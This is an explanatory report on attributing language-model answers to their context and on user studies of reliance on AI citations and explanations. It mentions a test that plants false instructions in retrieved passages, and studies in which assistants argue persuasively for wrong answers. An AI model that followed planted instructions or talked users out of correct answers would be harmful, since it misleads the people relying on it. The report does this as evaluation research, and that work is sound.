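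Participants rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two had tied in the removal test on the same model and dataset. Their ratings of C-LIME and PartitionSHAP did not differ significantly, although the two had scored 14.7 and 10.7 in that test. The study measured how accurate the scores seemed, and even specialists could not reliably tell how accurate they were. A pilot in which lawyers say the highlights look sensible therefore cannot replace a test that removes the clauses.

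### Repeating the calculation

Scores can differ between runs because the model chooses its words partly at random, or because the method tests a random sample of subsets. Software that keeps the original answer fixed and measures its probability avoids randomness in the answer, but still has to choose which subsets to test.

When software has access only to a model's text output, it has to measure how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* describes a procedure that runs the original prompt many times and measures how similar the answers are. It then replaces one word with a similar one, runs the new prompt many times and compares the two sets of answers. The word counts as influential only if the difference between the sets is larger than chance would explain.

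In an invented test of the laptop question, the assistant gives the 72-hour deadline in 18 of 20 runs with the policy clause and in 17 of 20 runs without it. That difference could easily be chance. A tool that ran each prompt only once could have scored the clause 1, 0 or −1.

Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, reduce the randomness from sampling subsets of documents. They run the model on at most ten subsets per document, apply Kernel SHAP repeatedly to random selections of those results, and average the scores. This brought the scores closer to exact Shapley values and made them more reproducible without extra model calls. Averaging can't make up for combinations of documents that the software never tested.

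### Shapley guarantees when answers are random

Developers often choose Shapley values for their mathematical guarantees. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the total effect of the context. Symmetry means that two clauses with identical effects get equal scores, and the null-player property means that a clause with no effect gets zero. Naudot and colleagues worked out which of these survive in different implementations:

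| Implementation | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, with a new answer for every comparison | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values, with one stored answer per subset | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

Efficiency fails if the model generates a new answer each time the formula uses a subset, because the formula uses most subsets more than once. With two passages, A and B, the result for A alone has a weight of +½ in A's score and −½ in B's score, which should cancel out when the scores are added. But if the model gives the 72-hour deadline in the run used for A's score (1) and leaves it out in the run used for B's score (0), the total is 0.5 too high.

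Storing one answer per subset and reusing it makes the scores add up exactly. It also cuts the number of model calls for three passages from 24 to 8. However, Naudot and colleagues warn that it can make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several answers per subset gives steadier scores, but they add up exactly only if the software also stores and reuses each average.

Symmetry and the null-player property hold only for the results the software recorded. If Article 34(1) has no real effect but the answer happens to change in a run without it, the article can still get a nonzero score, even with stored answers. A vendor's statement that its scores satisfy the Shapley axioms therefore doesn't rule out noise.

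### Changing the measurement

Rankings should also stay similar when the scalarizer, the function that turns an answer into a number, is changed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Rankings from BERTScore and from a measure based on a summarisation model had a correlation of 0.75 for the news summaries and 0.83 for the reading questions. They recommend using log probabilities where available. Among the measures that use only the answer's text, BERTScore gave the rankings closest to those from log probabilities on the summaries, and it tied with the summarisation-based measure on the questions.

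For the laptop answer, a developer could rank the passages by log probability and again by a test for "72 hours". If the policy ranks first on one and Article 34(1) on the other, the ranking may depend on wording unrelated to the deadline. The developer can also compare the rankings produced by deleting a clause, leaving a blank in its place or replacing it with an unrelated clause of the same length.

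With all of these methods, the model may be reacting to broken text unlike anything in its training, as mentioned earlier. One way to address this is to remove only whole clauses. Retrieval tools often supply two passages instead of three, so a prompt without Article 34(1) is ordinary. This doesn't help when testing single words, or when a remaining clause refers to the one removed.

Another reply is to replace a word instead of deleting it. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token that could stand in its place. For a prompt $p$, a response $r$ and the token at position $\mu$, the score is

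$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{t} P(r \mid p_{\mu \leftarrow t})\, P(t \mid p_{-\mu})}.$$

Here $p_{\mu \leftarrow t}$ is the prompt with token $t$ in that position, and $p_{-\mu}$ is the prompt with the position left open. Likely replacements count for more, so most of the weight falls on natural text. The method requires the model's full log probabilities and a sum over its whole vocabulary, so it takes a lot of compute.

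It also gives low scores to predictable words. If the rest of the prompt makes "72" 95 per cent likely, the score for "72" can't exceed $-\log 0.95$, or about 0.05, however much the answer depends on it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had a language model fill the gaps and found that more natural replacements don't necessarily give better scores.

### Planting a clause that decides the answer

A developer can create a case with a known result by changing the policy's deadline to 48 hours and removing every other deadline from the context. If the assistant answers "48 hours", the policy clause should get the top score.

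Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, ran a larger version of this test. They inserted a false instruction five times into long documents, split the documents into 100-word passages and asked each method for the five most influential ones. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts:

| Method | Share of selected passages that were planted | Share of planted passages found |
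|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Shapley, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Each passage tested alone | 0.94 | 0.77 |

Leave-one-out failed when there were several copies of a planted passage, because removing one copy left others that still produced the false answer. Testing each passage alone worked as well as TracLLM and took about four seconds instead of 404. But when two planted passages produced the false answer only in combination, testing each passage alone found 14 per cent of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95 per cent. A test set for a compliance tool should therefore include both repeated clauses and clauses that affect the answer only in combination.

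### When the model already knows the law

A planted 48-hour deadline is easy to detect because the model couldn't have produced it without the clause. The model has probably learned the real deadline in training, so it might produce that one even without the clause. Trinh and colleagues studied this situation by training three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then asked the models questions, each with six passages, three from that collection and three from outside it.

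They compared how four attribution methods ranked the passages before and after the training. Agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. With ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, scores tended to fall after training because the models needed the passages less. They also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the training texts. The best result was 52 per cent correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

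Whether this is a failure is debatable. If a model no longer needs a passage, a low score is accurate because removing the passage changes little. Trinh and colleagues want the score to reflect the knowledge a passage contributes, even when the model also has that knowledge from training. Either way, an officer can't tell from a low score whether a passage is irrelevant or contains something the model already learned in training. Perturbation curves don't expose the problem because they also rely on removing text.

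For a well-known regulation, the effect could be large. Suppose the laptop answer has a probability of 0.88 without passages and 0.90 with all three. Article 33(1) and the policy might then score 0.01 each. If the display rescales the scores to total 100 per cent, each gets 50 per cent, and the officer sees two documents that seem to account for the whole answer.

An internal rule that staff must call the security desk within four hours would score much higher, because the model can't have learned it from public text. If the EU adopts the 96-hour deadline, Article 33(1) might also score high at first, then drop when the company switches to a newer model that has learned the change, even though the article's legal force would stay the same. Attribution scores are therefore more informative about private or recent documents than about established law, and tests that use only invented facts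 will overstate how well the scores work.

### Rules and their exceptions

A single score per clause can't show how two clauses work together. For two clauses, the interaction is

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first}) - v(\text{second}) + v(\text{neither}),$$

where $v$ is the probability of the answer with those clauses in the prompt. Here are three invented cases:

| Relationship | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Shapley values | Interaction |
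|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both clauses | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 and 0.4 | +0.8 |
| Both clauses state the same deadline | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 and 0.4 | −0.8 |
| The second is an exception to the first | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 and −0.2 | −0.4 |

The first two cases have the same Shapley values, but their interactions have opposite signs. In the last row, the exception gets a score of −0.2 for the answer "yes, you must report". It has no effect on its own but lowers the probability of that answer by 0.4 when the rule is present. The officer needs to know that the exception limits the rule, and neither number shows this.

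Wang and colleagues noticed a related problem. Averaging a passage's effect over all orders dilutes its score if the passage matters only when another one is already in the prompt. They therefore average only the largest 20 per cent of the passage's effects. In one test with five planted documents, this raised the share of planted documents found from 0.78 to 0.90. These scores are no longer Shapley values and need not add up to the total effect. The method could also hide exceptional cases in which a passage has a negative effect.

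For legal text, the simplest remedy is to keep a rule and its exception in one unit. If they appear in separate articles, the tool can test linked pairs and show the officer both provisions together.

### The cost of scoring 40 clauses

Three passages have only eight subsets, but a real compliance question may come with 40 clauses. The table shows how many times the software would have to run the model:

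| Method | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion |
| Removing every single clause and every pair | 821 |
| Shapley values from 20 random orders | about 800 |
| Regression with ten samples per clause | about 400 |
| Leave-one-out | 41 |

At one call per second, exact Shapley values would take about 35,000 years to compute, the regression about seven minutes, and leave-one-out 41 seconds. Running calls in parallel reduces the time but not the cost. If answers vary between runs and the software repeats each prompt 20 times, even leave-one-out needs 820 calls.

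TracLLM saves work by searching in groups. To find five important clauses among 40, it would:

1. Split the clauses into eight groups of five and score each group.
2. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and drop the rest from the prompt.
3. Split the remaining groups in half and score them again.
4. Repeat until each group contains one clause.

With Shapley values from 20 random orders, this takes up to about 760 calls, only slightly fewer than the 800 needed to score all 40 clauses directly. The time saved comes from shorter prompts. In a test with 50 retrieved texts per question, Wang and colleagues measured 144 seconds for TracLLM and 304 for Shapley values, with equal accuracy. The gap grows with the length of the context, and at 40,000 words the Shapley calculation took 18 times as long.

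Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds every decisive text if each one is enough on its own to produce the answer, or if the answer requires all of them. The proof assumes that the Shapley values for the groups are exact and that the search looks for at least as many texts as are decisive. It doesn't cover an exception that weakens a rule, because that fits neither case.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up leave-one-out in several ways. It stores the model's calculations for the part of the prompt before the removed clause, which nearly halves the work in theory and made leave-one-out 1.6 times faster in practice. It can also remove whole groups of clauses first. For 40 clauses in eight groups of five, this takes nine calls, and testing the ten clauses in the best two groups takes another 11, for a total of 20 calls instead of 41.

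AttriBoT can also compute the scores with a smaller model from the same family. Scores from an eight-billion-parameter model had a 0.94 correlation with those from a 70-billion-parameter model, and a one-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Combining these methods made the calculation more than 300 times faster. But AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, so it can miss clauses that repeat each other, such as Article 33(1) and the policy. The smaller model may also contain less legal knowledge than the one that wrote the answer.

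Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, offer a different approach. Their method treats each clause as a dial that can go gradually from fully present to fully absent. It turns many dials at once in random combinations, uses gradients to measure how the output responds, and reconstructs the effect of removing each clause. For an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, the number of calls grows as

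$$\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\},$$

so beyond a certain point it no longer depends on the number of clauses $n$. The guarantee requires the output to respond smoothly enough to the dials, and the method needs access to the model's internals. With the constants in the proof, 40 clauses are too few to benefit, and the algorithm would simply remove each one. The experiment used only 12 passages and a one-billion-parameter model, and the researchers describe it as a proof of concept. The method may become useful for prompts with thousands of units, but it also estimates leave-one-out scores and so has the same trouble with repeated clauses.

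### Which scores belong on the officer's screen

These tests have no agreed pass mark, so a company has to set its own. A reasonable minimum before showing scores to professionals is that removing the top-scoring clauses changes the substance of the answer more than removing random ones, and that the same clauses score highest in repeated runs and with a second scalarizer. The method should also find clauses planted in the company's own documents, including clauses that appear more than once. For each question, the software should run the model once without any context and hide the scores if the answer stays the same.

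Even then, a short list of influential clauses is safer than decimal scores, since a difference between 0.21 and 0.24 may be noise. The tool should label these as clauses that influenced the answer, not clauses that support it. For the laptop question, a current model would probably give the same deadline without any documents, so the tool should show the officer the full text of Article 33(1), including its exception, and no scores.

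Developers can use much rougher scores because they can follow up with another experiment. If the assistant keeps answering "72 hours" after the law changes and the old policy clause has a high score, they can delete the clause and ask again to check whether it caused the error. Scores for single tokens, scores from a smaller stand-in model and scores that change between runs are all useful for this kind of debugging. An officer with a deadline can't run those checks and shouldn't have to interpret the scores.

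## Measuring whether users rely on the right answers

To find out whether a citation or attribution score improves decisions, a company has to give people questions with known answers and count how often they adopt the tool's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Trust ratings, satisfaction and overall accuracy are easier to collect, but they don't show whether people rely on the right answers.

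### What ratings and accuracy miss

Trust questionnaires predict behaviour only weakly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' scores on a trust scale with how often they followed an AI's advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for 18 per cent of the variation. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to give lower scores. A feature that gets a compliance officer to open the regulation could therefore lower the tool's trust rating while improving the officer's decisions.

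Suspicion doesn't necessarily protect users either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed four reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right or always wrong. On a fifth question, the assistant argued against their correct answer. Participants who never learned the correct answers still rated the two assistants differently for deceptiveness. But 48 per cent of those with the always-wrong assistant abandoned their correct answer on the last question, compared with 38 per cent of those with the always-right one, a difference that could be due to chance. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found that students expressed little trust in AI but relied on it heavily.

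Reliance can also change while trust stays the same. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), users switched to a classifier's correct advice more often when they saw highlights of the words that had influenced it. Average trust was 4.40 out of 7 with the highlights and 4.45 without. Satisfaction is also a weak measure of reliance, since people can like a tool for its speed. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study were mostly satisfied with assistants whose references they rarely opened.

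Overall accuracy at least measures decisions, but opposite behaviours can produce the same figure. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example with a tool that is right 70 per cent of the time. Two features each raise users' accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent. With one feature, users follow only 30 per cent of the tool's answers, all of them right. With the other, they follow 90 per cent and wrongly reject the other 10 per cent, all of which are right. A company that looked only at accuracy would consider the features equally good.

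### Counting right and wrong reliance

The simplest useful measures are two acceptance rates, one for the tool's right answers and one for its wrong answers. Both rates include cases where the user would have given the same answer without the tool. An officer who already knows the 72-hour deadline and sees it confirmed counts as having accepted a right answer, even though the tool didn't change the officer's answer.

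Schemmer and colleagues therefore record the user's own answer first and count only cases in which exactly one of the two is right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the tool could correct the user, and relative self-reliance (RSR) those where it could mislead the user:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the user switches to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the user is wrong and the tool is right}}$$

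$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the user keeps the right answer}}{\text{cases where the user is right and the tool is wrong}}$$

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) would both be 100 per cent for a user who always knew whether to trust the tool's answer or their own. But researchers disagree about which cases to count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found ten that used RAIR and RSR. Another ten used a more traditional definition, which counts a user as over-relying on the tool if they start with a wrong answer, get wrong advice and stay wrong. RAIR and RSR leave that case out, so over-reliance rates from different studies may not be comparable.

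A feature can also change how sure users are. Their confidence is well calibrated if they are right on about 80 per cent of the answers they feel 80 per cent sure of, and likewise at other levels. When Jones and colleagues tested their questions on 90 students who had no assistant, average confidence was 64 per cent and accuracy was 47 per cent, so the students were overconfident by about 17 points. A user who is 80 per cent sure of every answer and right on 80 per cent of them looks well calibrated, but that confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

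Trials should record users' confidence as a percentage, before and after they see the tool's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a five-point scale and found that explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. Without percentages, it is hard to tell how overconfident the participants were.

### Two features compared

Suppose a company tests two features on 100 yes-or-no compliance questions. Users alone are right on 70, and whether they are right is independent of whether the tool is. Feature X gives a RAIR of 50 per cent and an RSR of 90 per cent, and feature Y gives 90 and 50 per cent. Users keep a right answer when the tool agrees with it and stay wrong when both are wrong. The table shows how many questions they finally get right with a tool that is right on 80 questions and with one that is right on 50:

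| Who is right at first | Cases, tool right on 80 | Final right, X | Final right, Y | Cases, tool right on 50 | Final right, X | Final right, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 56 | 56 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Only the user | 14 | 12.6 | 7 | 35 | 31.5 | 17.5 |
| Only the tool | 24 | 12 | 21.6 | 15 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Neither | 6 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80.6 | 84.6 | 100 | 74 | 66 |

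With the better tool, Y scores four points higher than X, even though it leads users to abandon 7 right answers, compared with 1.4 for X. With the weaker tool, Y leaves users with fewer right answers than the 70 they would have got alone.

Simple acceptance rates would overstate how effectively both features get users to take good advice. Users accept 85 per cent of the tool's right answers with X and 97 per cent with Y, but they had already given most of these answers themselves. They also accept 37 per cent of its wrong answers with X and 65 per cent with Y.

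The calculation follows a formula from Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*. If $h$ is the user's accuracy alone and $a$ is the tool's,

$$\text{final accuracy} = ha + h(1-a)\,\text{RSR} + (1-h)a\,\text{RAIR}.$$

For these two features, the difference between Y and X is $0.4(a-h)$, so Y gives better results when the tool is more accurate than the user, and X when it is less accurate. If the users were experts who got 90 questions right alone, X would score higher even with the better tool, by 92.2 to 88.2. The ranking of the features can therefore change when the company updates the model, uses it for harder questions or gives it to more experienced staff.

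Berger and colleagues also separate two things that a feature can change: how well users distinguish right advice from wrong, and how willing they are to take advice at all. They use signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty. With $z$ as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the two measures are

$$d' = z(\text{RAIR}) - z(1-\text{RSR}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(\text{RAIR}) + z(1-\text{RSR})\bigr].$$

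A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a positive $c$ means reluctance to take advice. X and Y both have a $d'$ of 1.28, while $c$ is 0.64 for X and −0.64 for Y. Users are equally good at spotting errors with either feature, and Y only makes them more willing to take advice. A feature that improved users' calibration would raise $d'$, for example by increasing RAIR without lowering RSR.

Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, people adopted right advice that contradicted them in 34 per cent of cases and resisted wrong advice in 80 per cent, which gives a $d'$ of only about 0.43. Improving one of these rates can worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples made people more likely to adopt right advice (higher RAIR) but less likely to resist wrong advice (lower RSR).

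The better choice can change again depending on how serious each type of error is. With the tool that is right on 80 questions, Y causes 5.6 more harmful reversals than X but 9.6 fewer missed corrections, where users keep a wrong answer despite right advice. X is better if a harmful reversal is more than about 1.7 times as serious as a missed correction. A company might give reversals more weight because its own tool led a competent employee to abandon the right answer. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a score, F0.5, that similarly penalises following wrong advice more than rejecting right advice.

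In the lost laptop case, an unnecessary report wastes a few hours, while failing to report a risky breach violates the law. RAIR and RSR don't distinguish between these errors, so a trial should also count missed reports separately. Williams adds that the risk depends on how likely someone is to catch an error before it does harm. Nobody may notice a missing report, whereas an unnecessary one at least reaches the authority.

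### Answering first or seeing the tool first

Measuring RAIR and RSR requires participants to answer each question before they see the tool's answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this design. But an officer at work usually asks the assistant first. Answering without the tool first makes people think about the question and may tie them to their initial answer. Schemmer and colleagues warn that this can reduce over-reliance and may explain the low RAIR in their experiment. A trial with this design could therefore make a tool look safer and less useful than it would be at work.

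Showing the tool's answer immediately is more realistic, but then a company can directly measure only the two acceptance rates. It could show half the participants the tool's answer immediately and have the other half answer on their own first. If the first group accepts many more wrong answers, the second group's RSR is too optimistic for everyday use.

### Choosing the comparison groups

A trial of citations needs a control group that sees the same answers without citations. Otherwise it measures the effect of the tool as a whole. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) showed citations with every answer. They could compare answers whose citations the physicians found supportive with the rest, but the two sets may also have differed in difficulty or plausibility. The physicians also had to rate every source, which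 probably made them read more closely than usual.

Another group should work without the tool, as in one of the experiments by Cohen and colleagues. The company can then check whether the tool improves decisions, and can estimate unaided accuracy when the other groups see the tool's answer first. It should assign people to groups at random, because employees who volunteer for a new feature may be more careful or more enthusiastic than their colleagues.

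### Natural and planted errors

Researchers can test users with a tool's real mistakes or with false answers they plant. Planting gives researchers control, but the errors may be unusually easy or hard to catch. Users can easily refute an answer that gives a 96-hour deadline and cites the current Article 33(1) of the GDPR by opening the source. An answer that omits the exception for low-risk breaches is harder to catch, because everything in the answer matches the source. A trial that used only errors of the first kind would exaggerate how much citations help.

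Jones and colleagues planted errors by telling the model which answer to defend. An assistant told to persuade may mislead people more than one that is simply mistaken. But the model sometimes gave in to the participant, and the researchers dropped the six worst questions from their last experiment. Cohen and colleagues used the models' own mistakes and selected puzzles so that four in ten predictions were wrong. This avoids artificial errors, but puzzles that a model gets wrong may also be unusually hard for people.

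### How many errors to include

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is measured only on cases where the user is initially right and the tool is wrong, and a small trial of an accurate tool produces few of them. If the tool is right on 95 of 100 questions, users are right on 70, and their errors are independent, only 3.5 questions per 100 will be of this kind on average. Even in the trial by Chanda and colleagues, only 48 of 736 decisions were. The 95 per cent interval for RSR ran from 51 to 78 per cent, which is too wide to detect a modest difference between two features.

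Researchers therefore often increase the share of errors. The classifier used by Schemmer and colleagues was 86 per cent accurate, but they chose examples so that half its advice was wrong. A company can put the RAIR and RSR from such a trial into the formula above to estimate final accuracy at the tool's normal error rate. This assumes that users behave the same way when errors are rare. They may stop checking, and the trial would then have overestimated RSR.

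Feedback makes this problem worse. When Jones and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each question, 67 per cent of those whose assistant had always been right gave in to it on the last question, compared with 21 per cent of those whose assistant had always been wrong. A trial with many errors and immediate feedback teaches users a caution that most professionals would have little chance to learn at work, because they rarely find out soon whether an answer was wrong.

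Small trials also produce lucky results. Schoeffer and colleagues consider a tool that answers seven of ten yes-or-no questions correctly. They calculate that someone who accepts seven of its answers at random and rejects the other three has an 18 per cent chance of scoring higher than the tool.

### Participants, stakes and logs

Twenty of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used lay participants. Lay people are cheaper to recruit than experts, but they may not recognise that a cited article is the wrong one, so a trial that uses them can underestimate how much a source helps a lawyer. Experts also make fewer mistakes for the tool to correct and give more right answers that it could overturn. The safest choice is to test the people who will use the tool, on questions from their own work.

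Stakes affect how much effort people put into checking. Schemmer and colleagues paid participants 12 cents per correct answer, which is little compared with the consequences of a missed breach report. Raees and Papangelis note that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth much more to them, so a low-stakes trial may overstate over-reliance. The trial may also understate over-reliance by leaving out the deadlines and interruptions that keep an officer from checking. Using realistic time limits and asking participants to sign their answers would help reduce both errors.

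The software should log whether each participant opens a source, when, and for how long. If the citations have no effect, these logs can show whether people ignored them or opened them and still missed the errors. But a click doesn't prove that someone read the passage, and a user may read a preview without clicking. Conversation records are even less informative. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they show what users say next but little about their beliefs or later decisions.

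The main comparison should include everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they used the feature. Comparing people who opened sources with those who didn't would be misleading, because people may open sources mainly when a question is hard or an answer looks suspicious. Those who checked could then make more mistakes even if checking helped them.

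## Experiments on how sources and explanations change reliance

In most experiments with lay participants, model-written explanations lead people to accept more answers, whether right or wrong. The main exception is a test on logic questions, in which people given these explanations made better use of right answers and corrected more wrong ones. Relevant sources can help people reject wrong answers, but most people don't open them.

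### The same questions with and without sources

The answers that Kim and colleagues showed their 308 participants came from a fictional assistant called Theta. Each participant answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was right on half of them, but participants did not know this and got no feedback. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither:

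| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, which partly explains why participants agreed with wrong answers so often. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

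Explanations multiplied the odds of agreeing with a right answer by about 1.8, and their effect on agreement with wrong answers was not significantly different. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points, which could be due to chance, and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points. The difference between sources' effects on right and wrong answers was statistically significant.

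Sources alone gave the highest accuracy in this experiment, but they might not with a better tool. If participants behaved the same way, both features together would give higher accuracy than sources alone once the tool was right on more than about 57 per cent of questions. With a tool that was right on 90 of 100 questions, participants would get 74 right with both features and 69 with sources alone. They would also accept about eight of the ten wrong answers with both features, compared with seven with sources alone.

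Some explanations contained contradictions that revealed the error. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil, for example, put the country's population at 213 million, about half of the 430 million it gave for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. Only three questions had such contradictions, so part of the difference may be due to the questions themselves.

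### How often people open sources

Participants in this experiment opened a source for only 25.8 per cent of the answers that included sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one and 45 did so every time. Participants opened sources slightly less often when the answer also had an explanation, but that difference could be due to chance.

Opening a source roughly doubled the time spent on a question, from 1.08 to 2.11 minutes. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source got 37.0 per cent of the questions right, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who were shown sources but did not open them. Participants chose whether to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Those who clicked still got nearly two-thirds of these questions wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

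People seem to check sources more when someone is watching. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud on a video call while using ChatGPT, and they clicked sources at a rate of 63.8 per cent. A vendor that tests citations by watching a few users could therefore greatly overestimate how often people will open them at work.

### Irrelevant citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations raise trust even when they are unrelated to the answer. In March 2024, 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations came from a web search on the answer, while for others the software picked them at random from searches on other people's questions.

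Citations raised trust even when they were random, though random citations raised it less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over it, but did so for only 9.8 per cent of the answers with citations.

Ding and colleagues found that random citations had no clear benefit once people checked them. When participants had checked a random citation, they rated their trust in the answer at 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant. Trust was also lower whenever people checked a citation, but this may be because suspicious users check more often.

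They measured only trust, not whether the answers were right or whether anyone acted on them. Still, the results show a risk that Kim and colleagues could not test because all their sources were real and relevant. If an assistant cited an unrelated regulation for the laptop answer, an officer who never looked at the link might trust the answer more than if it had no citation.

### A document, three passages or an explanation

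At CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied people whose whole task was to check an AI's answers. They asked 162 participants to judge 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals. The answers gave details such as where a study took place and what it found, and on average 30 per cent were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model:

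| Measure | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer judged correctly | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers detected | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The percentages for right and wrong answers are calculated from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy were not significant, but the explanation group was significantly worse at detecting errors. A company that measured only speed and overall accuracy might choose to show the explanation without noticing that users missed most of the errors.

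The explanation seems to have changed people's willingness to accept answers more than their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The acceptance rates in the table give a discrimination score, $d'$, of about 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for the passages and 1.8 for the explanation. If only five of 100 answers were wrong and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the explanation group would judge the most answers correctly, about 95, compared with 90 for the full article and 84 for the passages. But it would miss three of the five errors, while the other groups would miss about one each.

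Participants in all three groups trusted the supporting material about equally. But the explanation raised trust in the AI that had produced the answers, even though the instructions said a different AI had written the explanation.

Irons and colleagues probably increased this effect by prompting the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. Asking the model to look for errors might have helped more. The researchers also excluded articles for which participants had not opened the supporting material, so the results describe people who look at that material, which many users of a real tool would not do.

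Accuracy was similar in all three groups for short answers, such as a location, but for lists and summaries, participants with the full article were more accurate than those with an explanation. This result was exploratory, but it suggests that a few passages may be enough to check a 72-hour deadline, while checking a summary of everything the company must do after a breach calls for the full text.

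### Neutral and persuasive explanations

Toning down the language may not solve the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which appeared alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

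Participants followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but they were not significantly more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, even though participants learned the right answer after each of their 20 decisions.

Extreme persuasion did not increase reliance further, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. It also slowed decisions, even though timing began only after the whole explanation had appeared. Marusich and colleagues used a single short text for each prediction, so a chatbot that argues back when a user disagrees could have a different effect.

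### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. In their first experiment, 27 students solved picture puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally either a written explanation or a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after they saw the answer, and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their average confidence barely changed after the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5), but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

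Two further experiments compared displays between groups of 20 students. One used picture puzzles, and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The AI was right on six of the ten questions in each. The table includes the two most different displays for the puzzles and all four for the LSAT. A participant corrected a wrong answer by rejecting it and choosing the right one:

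| Task and display | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, model-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, model-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
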